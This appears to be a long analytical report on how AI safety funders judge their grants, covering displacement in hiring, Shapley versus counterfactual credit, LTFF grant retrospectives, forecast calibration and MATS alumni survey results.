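For junior researchers, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that AI safety lacks posts rather than people. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. At the end of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations have too few senior people to supervise the able juniors who apply, so they hire people who need almost no supervision. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected the 69 posts that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6% of them, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly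 senior title. Eight organisations are a small sample, and many jobs are never advertised, but the gap is very wide.

The evidence suggests that experienced people are harder to replace. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers said they struggle most to find people who can lead work independently. Żurek says research managers, heads of operations and grantmakers are scarce too. If so, a grant that brings in an experienced operations director probably displaces nobody, while a grant that adds another promising junior researcher may displace someone quite similar.

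This evidence is weaker than a labour economist would like. MATS and BlueDot train people for the field and have a stake in what employers say they need. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, and none of these sources tracks how long posts stay open. Some of the interview study's findings also do not fit a simple shortage of either kind. One organisation regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified, yet posts elsewhere stayed empty for months, and some employers said they preferred an empty post to a wrong hire. The study drew on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and only seven people on the employers' side, so it may overstate how unreasonable employers are.

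If employers leave posts empty when no applicant suits them, displacement is lower than the number of applicants suggests, because a post might have stayed empty without the person they hired. But a junior hire also needs supervision from a senior researcher. Where supervision is scarce, that hire displaces another junior researcher even if the organisation was willing to pay both.

A funder could learn a lot by asking each employer, when it hires a funded person, who else was on the shortlist and what it would have done if that person had not applied. Programmes rarely ask this, though 80,000 Hours has come close. It reported that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

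### When two funders claim the same career

Suppose a student takes a course on AI safety, then receives a stipend, and then leaves her profession to become a safety researcher. She would not have switched without both the course and the stipend. The course's funder asks what would have happened without the course and finds that she would have stayed in her old profession, so it credits the course with the whole change. The stipend's funder reaches the same conclusion about the stipend, so together they count one career change twice.

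Joey described how this can mislead donors. A person gives $1,000 to charity after coming across four organisations, each of which spent $500 on attracting donors. Each can report raising $2 for every $1 spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

Funders can just as easily make the opposite error. If either the course or the stipend alone would have been enough, each funder finds that its grant had no impact, because removing that grant changes nothing. Yet the student did change career, and would not have done so without any help. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. If ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, none of them counts as having made a difference, because the other nine would have released it anyway.

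The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, avoids both errors. The evaluator imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the value their arrival adds. A contributor's share is the average over all the orders. With n contributors there are n! orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), so the formula is:

share of contributor i = (1 ÷ n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [value once i has arrived − value just before i arrived]

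A course and a stipend can come in only two orders. Suppose the career change is worth 100. If the student needs both, the first adds 0 and the second adds 100. If either is enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds 0. In both cases, the course and the stipend each average 50 across the two orders.

| | Counterfactual impact of the course | Counterfactual impact of the stipend | Sum | Shapley share of each |
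|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student needs both | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Sempere prefers this rule mainly because it is the only one that meets four simple requirements: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and a contributor's shares for two separate steps add up to their share for both together.

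Halstead sees no problem with the 200%, because he argues that the two claims should not be added. "What if the course had not existed?" and "What if neither had existed?" are different questions, and the answer to the second is 100.

### Which figure should guide a funding decision

The strongest example in Sempere's favour involves two donors with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a $1,000 project that does 10. If each expects the other to join the large project, each thinks joining would cause 15 units of good and funding a small project only 10. Both therefore choose the large project, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. If they used Shapley values, each would get credit for 7.5 units from the large project or 10 from a small one, so both would fund small projects. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial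 Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for people who cooperate.

In reply to a similar argument, Halstead said that two donors who understood counterfactuals would talk to each other, since agreeing to fund the small projects adds 5 units. He also gave a case in which credit shares mislead donors. Suppose a $2 contribution would make a project worth $1 billion succeed, and the contributor's share of the credit is one billionth. That share is worth $1, so a donor who decided by credit share would keep the $2, and the world would lose $1 billion.

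Critics of Sempere's post made the same point with his own two donors. If one donor has already paid $1,000 towards the large project and cannot get it back, the second donor's $1,000 can do 15 units of good there or 10 elsewhere, but a donor who goes by the Shapley share of 7.5 would wrongly choose the 10. Defenders answered that this misapplies the method. Once a donor's payment cannot be reversed, that donor is no longer a player, and the second donor's share of the large project is the full 15. The two sides then agree on what the second donor should do, but still disagree about how often other funders' decisions are really fixed. One defender pointed out that large funders deal with each other year after year and adjust to each other's habits, so if one funder always waits for others to pay first, the others will eventually stop paying.

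I think the table above gives a funder deciding about one grant good reason to use counterfactual impact. Suppose the course will run regardless. If the student needs both the course and the stipend, cancelling the stipend loses 100, and if either is enough, cancelling it loses nothing. The stipend's Shapley share is 50 in both cases, so it would mislead the funder either way.

Costs make this harder to judge when two grants depend on each other. A reply to Joey's post gives the example of one organisation that spends $6 on research and another that spends $6 publicising it. Together they raise $10 for good charities, but neither would raise anything alone. A donor who looks only at the publicity sees $6 turning into $10, but the pair spends $12 to raise $10. If the research will go ahead regardless, the donor should pay for the publicity. If each organisation carries on only because the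 other does, the donor should fund neither. A donor large enough to pay for both should compare the total cost with the total result.

Coefficient Giving is often in the position of that large donor, because it funds training programmes as well as many of the organisations that hire their graduates. It can add up everything it spent on the path from first course to first job and ask whether the career was worth the total, without dividing the credit between its own grants. When the LTFF gives $40,000 to someone who has already finished a course, it can usually take the course as given and ask only what the stipend adds.

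Shapley shares are more useful for dividing credit afterwards, for instance when several funders want to report results to their donors without counting the same career twice. But the shares depend on how the evaluator lists the contributors. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations in an Indian state. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if the evaluator lists ten government agencies separately, all of them necessary. An evaluator of MATS would have to decide whether to count the mentor, the office and each funder separately, and the programme's share would fall with each contributor added.

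### Where a programme's estimate of its own influence comes from

In practice, many programmes use a shortcut. Impact Academy, which runs fellowships, has explained its scoring with an imaginary fellow. Before the programme, staff rate her expected career contribution at 2. Afterwards she is applying for full-time jobs in a priority field, and they rate it at 10. They put the programme's influence on the change at 10%, and the score is:

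(value after − value before) × own influence = (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8

The 0.1 comes from asking the fellow and the staff how much of the change was due to the programme. It is partly self-reported, with the weaknesses of any survey answer about influence. The score is proportional to it, so if the staff had settled on 0.3, the score would have been 2.4.

It is also unclear what the 0.1 means. The fellow may mean that there is a 10% chance she would not have changed course without the programme, in which case 0.8 is an estimate of counterfactual impact. Or she may mean that the programme was about a tenth of the reason, which is a share of credit. The student with the course and the stipend might well answer "half" about each, but the true counterfactual figure for each would be 100% if she needed both and zero if either alone was enough. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had this problem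 when it asked campaign groups how much credit they deserved for a policy change. A commenter from the organisation recalled answers such as "40%" and could not work out what they meant. Asking when the change would have happened without the group worked better.

Impact Academy's score of 0.8 implies that the fellow would have reached 9.2 without the programme, since 10 − 9.2 = 0.8. Whether 10% understates the programme's influence depends on what staff knew about her at the start. If they would have expected her to reach only 6 on her own, the programme's influence was 50% and the score should be 4. Staff can write down that expectation before the programme begins, and later compare it with what became of similar applicants who did not get a place.

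The formula also leaves out displacement. If the fellow takes a junior post that a runner-up would have filled 80% as well, and the runner-up then leaves the field, only about a fifth of the 0.8, or 0.16, remains.

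## What have published reviews of past grants found, and why are there so few?

A funder can check an estimate of what a grant would achieve by looking at what happened a few years later, but AI safety funders have published very few such reviews. In 2021, an outsider working alone did the most informative public review, mostly with a search engine.

### A review of 23 early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere looked up what had become of the grants the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. The fund had recently moved from supporting mostly established organisations to making more numerous and more speculative grants, and some readers had harshly criticised the new grants at the time. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site used by many of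 the field's donors and grantees, and compared what he found with the fund's published reasons for each grant. He had not seen the applications and contacted few people, and he described the exercise as getting 80% of the value in 20% of the time.

| Rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
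| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He also did not rate grants he knew about from private conversations where nobody expected an evaluation. In a small field, the grantees an evaluator knows personally may well be more active than the others, so the remaining 23 grants could look worse than the full set.

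Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants. One of them gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views when the fund made the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected. That rating rests on view counts. He said that what matters is whether the videos produce researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, and he could not tell whether they did.

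The second grant, of $50,000, went to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for a community centre in Moscow called Kocherga. Its website is in Russian, so Sempere wrote to Matyuhin, who said the grant had kept the centre going until 2020 and that it had since become financially independent. It had moved online and was running 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, based mainly on what Matyuhin told him.

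A reader asked whose expectations the ratings referred to. He replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose the fund had given for it or something similarly valuable. A modest project that achieved its purpose therefore gets the same rating as an ambitious one that did. Another reader pointed out that among the 17 grants with a real rating, six did better than expected, five did as expected and six did worse. Accurate expectations would produce roughly that spread whether the grants were excellent or mediocre.

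Sempere found that grantees who had already done similar work did much better than those who had not. Conferences and workshops generally took place as planned. A colleague who read the full, private version said that few of the ratings surprised him, and that a regular reader of the two forums could have guessed most of them. Sempere read the same forums, so his ratings may partly reflect grantees' reputations, though it could also be easy to tell which grantees do well.

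### How much the missing grants matter

Sempere knew almost nothing about six of the 23 grants. Suppose a grant succeeds if it did at least as well as expected. The success rate then depends on how one treats those six:

- If they all failed, 11 of 23 succeeded, or 48%.
- If one leaves them out, 11 of 17 succeeded, or 65%.
- If they all succeeded, 17 of 23 did, or 74%.

If the ratings of the grants with known outcomes are right, the true success rate lies between the first and last figures. With s known successes and u unknown outcomes among n grants, these bounds are s/n and (s + u)/n. The gap between them is u/n, the share of grants with unknown outcomes, which here is 26 percentage points. Rating the other 17 grants more carefully would not narrow the gap, but finding out what happened to one of the six with unknown outcomes would narrow it by about four points.

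Leaving out the unknown grants gives a sensible middle figure only if they resemble the rest. They were larger, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000, and account for 36% of the money. Sempere at first assumed that grantees he could not find online had produced nothing, but when he followed up on some of them, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. This suggests that the lowest bound is too pessimistic. If even one of the six did as well as expected, more than half of the 23 grants succeeded.

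Sempere calls the result "a 30 to 40% success rate", but his table does not support that figure, which is lower than the table's own worst case by number of grants. He does not explain it. He may have counted the five grants he left out as failures, which would give 11 of 28 grants (39%) and 33% of the money. Or he may have counted only the grants that beat expectations, which were six of the 17 with a rating (35%).

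The sample is also small. Even if 65% were exactly right for these 17 grants, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of similar grants would run from about 41% to 83%. The fund changed a lot after 2019, so the figure is weak evidence about its later grants.

### When a few grants carry most of the value

Many AI safety funders make long-shot bets of the kind described earlier, and call this hits-based giving. Under this approach, the share of grants that succeed says little about whether the fund did well. Here are two invented funds that each make 20 grants of $50,000:

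| | Cautious fund | Long-shot fund |
|---|---|---|
| Grants that succeed | 13 (65%) | 3 (15%) |
| Value of the successes | 13 worth $100,000 each | 2 worth $200,000 each, 1 worth $5 million |
| Total value | $1.3 million | $5.4 million |
| Value per dollar spent | $1.30 | $5.40 |

The long-shot fund has an 85% failure rate but does four times as much good. If its one large success had failed, its success rate would have fallen only from 15% to 10%, but its value per dollar would have fallen from $5.40 to $0.40.

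This makes missing outcomes a more serious problem. An unknown grant can shift a success rate by only one grant's share, but its effect on the total value has no such limit. If a reviewer of the long-shot fund could not trace the $5 million grant, the fund would look like a waste of money. Any of Sempere's six untraceable grants might be worth more than the other 17 together. His highest rating also has no upper limit, so it could include both a project that slightly beat its plan and one that was a hundred times better. One reader suggested adding a category for extreme successes and focusing mainly on it.

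Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first, but added that it might show the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. Another reader thought results this positive meant the fund was taking too little. That makes sense if most available projects are failures, safe projects of little value, or rare but very large successes, because a fund with hardly any failures is then probably choosing the safe ones. Sempere doubted that real projects look like this. A research organisation such as the Centre for the Governance of AI can have any amount of influence, from slight to very large, and he would expect less of it if it failed repeatedly. Even so, someone who does not know which kinds of project a fund was choosing between cannot tell whether a 50% success rate is good or bad. A reviewer with limited time would learn more by looking hard for the few largest successes and estimating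 their size and what the grants contributed.

### Later reviews

Sempere was surprised that neither the LTFF nor one of its large donors had already done such a review. The head of EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, welcomed it and suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that readers rated highly enough, whatever its findings. He also planned for the fund to review its own grants, privately to help its managers make better decisions and publicly to show donors its biggest successes. A list of the biggest successes would suit a hits-based fund, provided the fund also reported its total spending.

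In 2023 the LTFF's managers said they were evaluating their grants for learning new skills and trying to have outside groups do most of the work to reduce bias. In 2024 one of them said the fund was unhappy with the results of some evaluations it had commissioned, and that he was looking for a better approach. The fund does not appear to have published a retrospective since.

The 2024 remark was a reply to an EA Forum user who had looked through the fund's grants database. His first example was a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. He said he had found many worse cases, including creators who had produced barely any content and independent researchers with no published papers. The manager agreed that speculative publicity grants had rarely worked out. He also asked for the list so that he could check it against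 the fund's internal progress reports, which might disagree with it. They may well have, since a missing paper is weak evidence of failure in this field, but readers of the exchange could see only the critic's evidence.

The manager also noted that the fund had made the grant when money was plentiful and its standard was lower. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, and its managers calculated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have met the new one. A retrospective should therefore judge the decision by the standard of the time, and use the current standard to decide whether to make similar grants again.

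Other funders have published reports that describe grants without rating them. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), on a fund for global catastrophic risks, includes "spotlights" on individual grantees. One describes a $250,000 grant to Pacific Forum to launch a dialogue between American, Russian and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons and catastrophic risk. The description shows donors what their money paid for, but not whether the talks changed anything. Nobody can calculate a success rate from selected examples.

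Some outsiders have evaluated the funds themselves. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, said in 2023 that nobody had independently evaluated charity evaluators and grantmakers before it began to. Its review, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, covers the LTFF and the Longtermism Fund, which is run by Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors. The researchers asked whether each fund's way of choosing grants was likely to produce good ones and examined some recent grants, but did not measure what past grants had achieved. They concluded that the LTFF had strong applicants and a good basic process, but needed to improve the quantity, diversity and quality of the reasoning it recorded for its grants.

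Giving What We Can recommended both funds, partly because it knew of no clearly better way to give to reduce global catastrophic risks. It spent only about ten researcher-days evaluating each organisation, including planning and correspondence. It also disclosed a conflict of interest, as it had helped start Longview's fund in 2022 and had written its publicity. A judgement about process is still useful to a donor choosing a fund today, but a fund with a sensible process can still make grants that achieve little.

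Even these evaluations are now out of date. In *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can listed both funds among its next priorities for re-evaluation, but EA Funds and Longview have since announced that they are closing them. A new Transformative AI Fund has a remit similar to the LTFF's, but according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it has a new team and a different scope, so the 2023 evaluation does not apply to it. Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators and had hoped to complete several evaluations in this area in 2026, but has had to scale back. It is evaluating Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy this year, according to *Risks and Resilience Fund*.

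The LTFF's closure may also make its old grants harder to review. Its managers knew why they made each grant and what the grantees reported, and much of that was never public. If they move on without leaving good records, a later reviewer will be in much the same position as Sempere was in 2021.

### Forecasts written at the time of the grant

A funder can avoid arguments about what it expected by recording its expectations as probabilities. Staff at Coefficient Giving have done this for years. When they recommend a grant, they can add predictions, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in at least two more European countries by a given date. Later they mark each prediction true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the results across all the organisation's causes. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them true or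 false.

He used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × the sum of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, and Coefficient Giving's staff did only modestly better, at 0.217.

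The score combines two skills, one of which is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Prieto found that the staff were reasonably well calibrated overall. The main exception was that only slightly more than half of the predictions they made with more than 90% confidence came true. There were only eight of these, but a forecaster who was right 95% of the time would get three or more out of eight wrong less than once in a hundred tries.

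The other skill is resolution, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. About half of the predictions came true, so someone who always said 50% would have been almost perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between grants. With that base rate, resolution can range from 0 to 0.25, and the staff scored 0.037. They would have scored about the same by sorting the predictions into two equal piles, one in which 69% came true and one in which 31% did. They had some ability to predict which projects would reach their milestones, but not much. Prieto suggests that this is partly because they wrote most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and he is unsure whether spending longer would be worth the time.

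These figures are the best public evidence of how well a major AI safety funder predicts what its grantees will do, but they have limits. Staff usually marked their own predictions and may have given themselves the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. By March 2022, 1,345 predictions had come due, and 45% of them still had no true-or-false result. Prieto warns that the scored predictions are probably not a random sample, because staff usually mark predictions when they consider renewing a grant. He doesn't report results for AI safety grants separately. The predictions are mostly about outputs and early results, such as whether a grantee will hire analysts or whether the funder will want to renew.

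Most funders have done less than this. Even GiveWell (2024), which recommends global health charities whose results are much easier to measure, only began gathering its forecasts in one database in 2023. Of the 660 it had made about grants between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results. The LTFF's managers used to score each application from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average was high enough. The fund could compare those scores with what the grantees later did and publish the comparison without naming anyone, but it does not appear to have done so. The comparison would show whether the managers could tell good applications from merely acceptable ones.

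### Why funders publish so little

Sempere (2021) considered five options for his review, ranging from publishing every rating to publishing only the summary, and chose to publish the summary and two examples. He explains why in *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community*. Researchers whose projects failed were mostly taking reasonable risks, and a bad public review could hurt their feelings and their reputation. Many of the LTFF's grantees are at the start of their careers. His ratings were also speculative, and a mistake would do the most harm to the person it was about. However, readers would have learned more from the full list and could have corrected his errors.

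A rough calculation supports Sempere's choice. Suppose 60 of 100 grants succeeded, and a quick review gets one in five wrong in each direction. The reviewer will call 44 grants failures, but 12 of those (27%) were successes. If the names are public, twelve people will be wrongly labelled as failures. The overall success rate will still come out at 56% instead of 60%, because the errors in the two directions mostly cancel. A quick review can therefore give a usable summary while being too inaccurate to publish name by name. The argument for withholding names is much weaker for organisations with millions of dollars in grants, which can answer for themselves, and Sempere thought it fair to evaluate them publicly.

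Privacy also limits what reviewers can find. EA Funds decided to let grantees opt out of public reports, as *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* explains. One donor replied that he would be less willing to give if the fund paid for things like personal mental health support, and suggested publishing totals by grant type, without names. The fund's representative liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to stay out of even broad categories.

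The LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. About one in six grantees (52, who received $1.41 million in total) asked not to be publicly reported. If a quarter of the remaining grants were too hard to trace, as in Sempere's sample, an outsider would know nothing about roughly 38% of all the grants, and the lowest and highest possible success rates would be about 38 percentage points apart.

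Funders most often cite a lack of staff time. At three hours a grant, reviewing all 327 would take about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year of one person's work. The salary would be less than 1% of what the fund paid out, but the few people best able to judge the grants were also choosing new ones, and applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Whether the review would have been worth half a year depends on how much it would have improved later decisions. If it had made the next $12 million in grants 2% more valuable, the gain would have been about $240,000.

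An LTFF manager once planned to save time by reviewing old grants only when the same people applied again. The fund would be deciding about them anyway, so someone would take the review seriously. But people whose projects went badly are probably less likely to reapply, so a fund that reviewed only returning applicants would overestimate how well its grants had done.

Funders also worry about how people will react to published reviews. An EA Funds employee argued that outsiders expect funders to answer every criticism of a published analysis, which makes openness very burdensome for any one organisation. That concern is reasonable, but a funder can say in advance that it will correct factual errors and won't answer every other criticism. The same employee thought Coefficient Giving's internal analyses were good and wished they were public. A leader at MATS says that Coefficient Giving has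 carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and has never published them. If so, some of the evidence missing from public debate already exists.

Grantees have their own reasons not to publish reviews. The MATS leader said that AI Safety Camp, a small training programme, probably commissioned an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while programmes with secure funding had little reason to. Publishing can take little effort when the assessment already exists. In 2026, after an evaluation specialist published an audit of 17 training programmes, ML4Good, which runs training camps, released an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application.

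### Who should do the judging

The audit set off an argument on the EA Forum over whether independent evaluators would do better than the grantmakers themselves. The MATS leader doubted they would, arguing that Coefficient Giving employs most of the people who are good at judging AI safety work and that an outsider without their technical knowledge could easily reward the wrong things. For example, researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, has made AI safer or has mainly sped up its commercial use. An evaluator who counted the method's adoption as a success would be taking a side in that disagreement, possibly without knowing it.

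His critics replied that independent evaluation is standard practice in other fields. A grantmaker's job, they said, is to pick the best available grants, which is different from measuring what a past grant changed. GiveWell chooses which health programmes to fund but relies on specialists to measure their effects. Knowing a lot about AI safety does not teach anyone how to estimate what would have happened without a grant, and few people in the field are trained to do it. The MATS leader later agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by a grantmaker. He said he would welcome a GiveWell for AI safety, but that people with the right expertise were very hard to hire and that MATS could not fund it without a conflict of interest.

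By the end, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a capable independent team could exist. But different parts of a review need different people. An outsider with little technical knowledge can choose which grants to examine, decide in advance what will count as success, and contact the grantees. Judging the quality of alignment research takes an expert, but not necessarily the person who approved the grant. A funder could ask two researchers to rate the work without telling them who paid for it, although in such a small field they would sometimes guess. Coefficient Giving could also test how much independence matters by asking someone else to mark 100 of the predictions its staff have already marked. If the second marker mostly agreed, the concern about self-marking would matter much less.

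Another complaint, made in 2025 by the former head of the Center for AI Policy, is that AI safety funders have no written criteria against which anyone could judge a grant. Several of the main funders had rejected his group, which lobbied the US Congress. He published rejection emails from Coefficient Giving and Longview that contained no scores or benchmarks. In its email, Coefficient Giving praised the group's policy ideas but found its lobbying record too weak, without saying what record would have been good enough. Coefficient Giving does list what it considers in AI governance applications, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but says it weighs these holistically.

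He had previously run funding competitions for homelessness services, where applicants could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as they had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored anything that could not be counted, and everyone could see the final ranking. He argued that without such criteria, funders also cannot learn which of their reasons for making grants were good.

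One grantmaker objected that applicants would aim for whatever the funder counted. For instance, a lobbying group scored on how many meetings it held with congressional staff could hold hundreds of pointless ones. An LTFF manager said that the fund deliberately includes people with different principles and so has no single set of criteria. The former head of the lobbying group thought that a good rubric could also score the quality of meetings, and that funders should be free to overrule it if they explained why.

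He had lost his own funding, so he had an interest in the outcome, but the emails clearly show the lack of detail. His remedy fits homelessness services better than AI safety, because an apartment has a known value to the person who moves in, while nobody knows how many points a briefing for a senator should earn. A rubric with many parts also tends to favour applicants who are fairly good at everything, and a hits-based fund may prefer someone extraordinary at one thing. A short note would be enough for a later review. If the Center's funders had written in 2023 that they expected its proposals to appear in at least one bill within two years, and had given a probability, both sides could have checked in 2025.

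## Do grants for training and career changes bring people into the field?

Checking whether someone took a job is easier than checking whether a briefing influenced a bill, because most people list their jobs online. Several programmes have counted how many of their former participants now work in AI safety, and the shares are usually high. Estimating how many would have entered the field without the programme is much harder, because most people who apply for a course on AI safety already care about the subject. Nearly all the evidence that a programme changed participants' plans is self-reported attribution, meaning a participant's own estimate of how much a grant or programme changed what they did.

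### Coefficient Giving's survey of the field

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team ran large surveys in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its own grants. The team asked people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. In one part of the 2023 survey, 329 respondents named, in their own words, the four influences that had mattered most to them. They could give any answer, such as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Asya Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

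| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The team sorted the written answers into these groups by hand, sometimes subjectively. But people had to recall programmes unaided, so their answers are better evidence than ticks on a list of grantees. Since 60% named one, the programmes very likely influenced at least some people.

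The ranking is weak evidence of which programme works best, though. University groups had been recruiting students for years by 2023, while MATS was still new and small. A programme that reached ten times as many people would probably get more mentions even if it did less for each of them. The 60% also depends on how much of the field the team was funding, which was a lot.

People can also name an influence that did not change where they ended up. One grantmaker whom Asya Bergal quotes credits a career grant and a fellowship with making them useful much sooner, but thinks they "probably would've eventually found [their] way into AI governance work regardless". This person could honestly list both among their top four influences.

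### The people the survey could not reach

A more serious problem with the survey is selection bias. The team wanted to learn whether its programmes bring people into the field, but it asked people who were already in the field or close to it. It heard nothing from students who attended a university group for a term and then went into other careers.

Suppose 1,000 students are equally interested in AI safety, and 100 of them end up working in it. Of those 100, 60 once belonged to a university group. A survey of the 100 would find that 60% had been in a group, however many of the other 900 had been in one too. But the effect of the groups depends entirely on that number:

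| Students who joined a group | Joiners who entered the field | Others who entered the field | People the groups added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60 of 400 (15%) | 40 of 600 (7%) | about 33 |
| 600 | 60 of 600 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 0 |
| 750 | 60 of 750 (8%) | 40 of 250 (16%) | −60 |

In the first row, the groups more than double a student's chance of entering the field. In the second they have no effect, and in the third they put people off. The third case is possible: Asya Bergal herself says this work can do harm by alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, though she thinks the benefits have been much larger. The survey would not include anyone alienated in this way.

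Even a funder with all the numbers in the table would need to be careful about crediting the groups. Real students are not equally interested, and the most interested are the most likely to join a group. The 15% and 7% in the first row could therefore both be right even if the groups had no effect.

### What MATS alumni report

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes have about theirs. In 2024, 72 alumni answered its survey, a response rate of 46%, so it must have surveyed about 157 people. Of the 72, 78% (about 56) were working on alignment.

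About 85 people did not answer the survey, which leaves the same kind of gap as the grants Sempere could not trace. The true share who worked on alignment is about 36% if none of them did, 63% if half did, and 90% if all did. It is probably below the 78% found among respondents, because people who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it. Looking up the 85 online would take perhaps two days and settle most of the uncertainty.

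In the same survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers makes it hard to tell how many publications depended on MATS. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" a 70% chance. If everyone in that 78% answered "possibly", MATS would be responsible for about 16% of respondents' publications (0.78 × 0.2). If everyone answered "probably", it would be responsible for about 55% (0.78 × 0.7). Publishing the two answers separately would narrow the range.

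About 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The evaluation specialist who audited 17 training programmes in 2026 considered this possibly the most significant finding in the report, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That suspicion is reasonable, but the answer is not direct evidence for it, since someone may be willing to attend MATS unpaid because they couldn't find a mentor elsewhere. The answer mainly suggests that these people didn't need the stipend, which is useful to a funder deciding how to spend money within the programme.

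The scholars' answers about what they might otherwise have done are more helpful. Among MATS's winter 2023–24 scholars, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% might have done such research with a mentor, 21% might have taken a technology job outside alignment, and 13% might have taken classes. The programme probably changed most for those who would have taken an ordinary technology job, and least for those who would have found a mentor anyway. A funder could later ask whether people in these groups ended up doing different work.

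Some individual answers are more precise than a percentage of influence because they separate whether something would have happened from when. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland, of the research organisation Timaeus, says that its research agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. But MATS chose which alumni to quote, and it had a reason to leave out founders who think the programme did little for them.

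### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 responded. The results appear in *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), which has no named author but is almost certainly MATS's own work, because it uses the programme's internal application data and makes recommendations for the next cohort. *MATS fellow selection* warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that readers should treat the results as an upper bound. Clay's dataset, described below, includes 218 MATS participants and alumni found on LinkedIn alone, so the response rate was probably at most slightly above half.

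The analysis covers the 106 respondents from the fourth cohort onwards. Adding up the cohorts in MATS's table of outcomes gives about 101 people (95%) at AI safety organisations and about 86 (81%) at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Both figures can be right only if at least three quarters of the respondents were in both categories. Someone on a company's safety team might reasonably count as both, but it seems unlikely that so many alumni were in that position. The written summary also gives the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+", although no cohort in the table is below 83%. A funder should not rely on either column until MATS explains how it classified employers.

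The publication figures are more plausible. About 68 of the 106 (64%) reported a publication since the programme. In the two most recent cohorts, only 12 of 33 reported one, compared with 56 of 73 in the earlier cohorts. This is probably mostly because recent alumni had less time to publish, although the analysis also counts a blank answer as no publication. Comparing cohorts at the same date would therefore put the newest one at a disadvantage.

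The written summary is also misleading about how the programme helped. In MATS's table, alumni mentioned better research or technical skills most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Yet the summary describes professional connections and a stronger CV as the dominant answers, and skills as less common. Skills are less common only if the other three are added together, which gives 75 mentions, and some alumni probably gave more than one answer.

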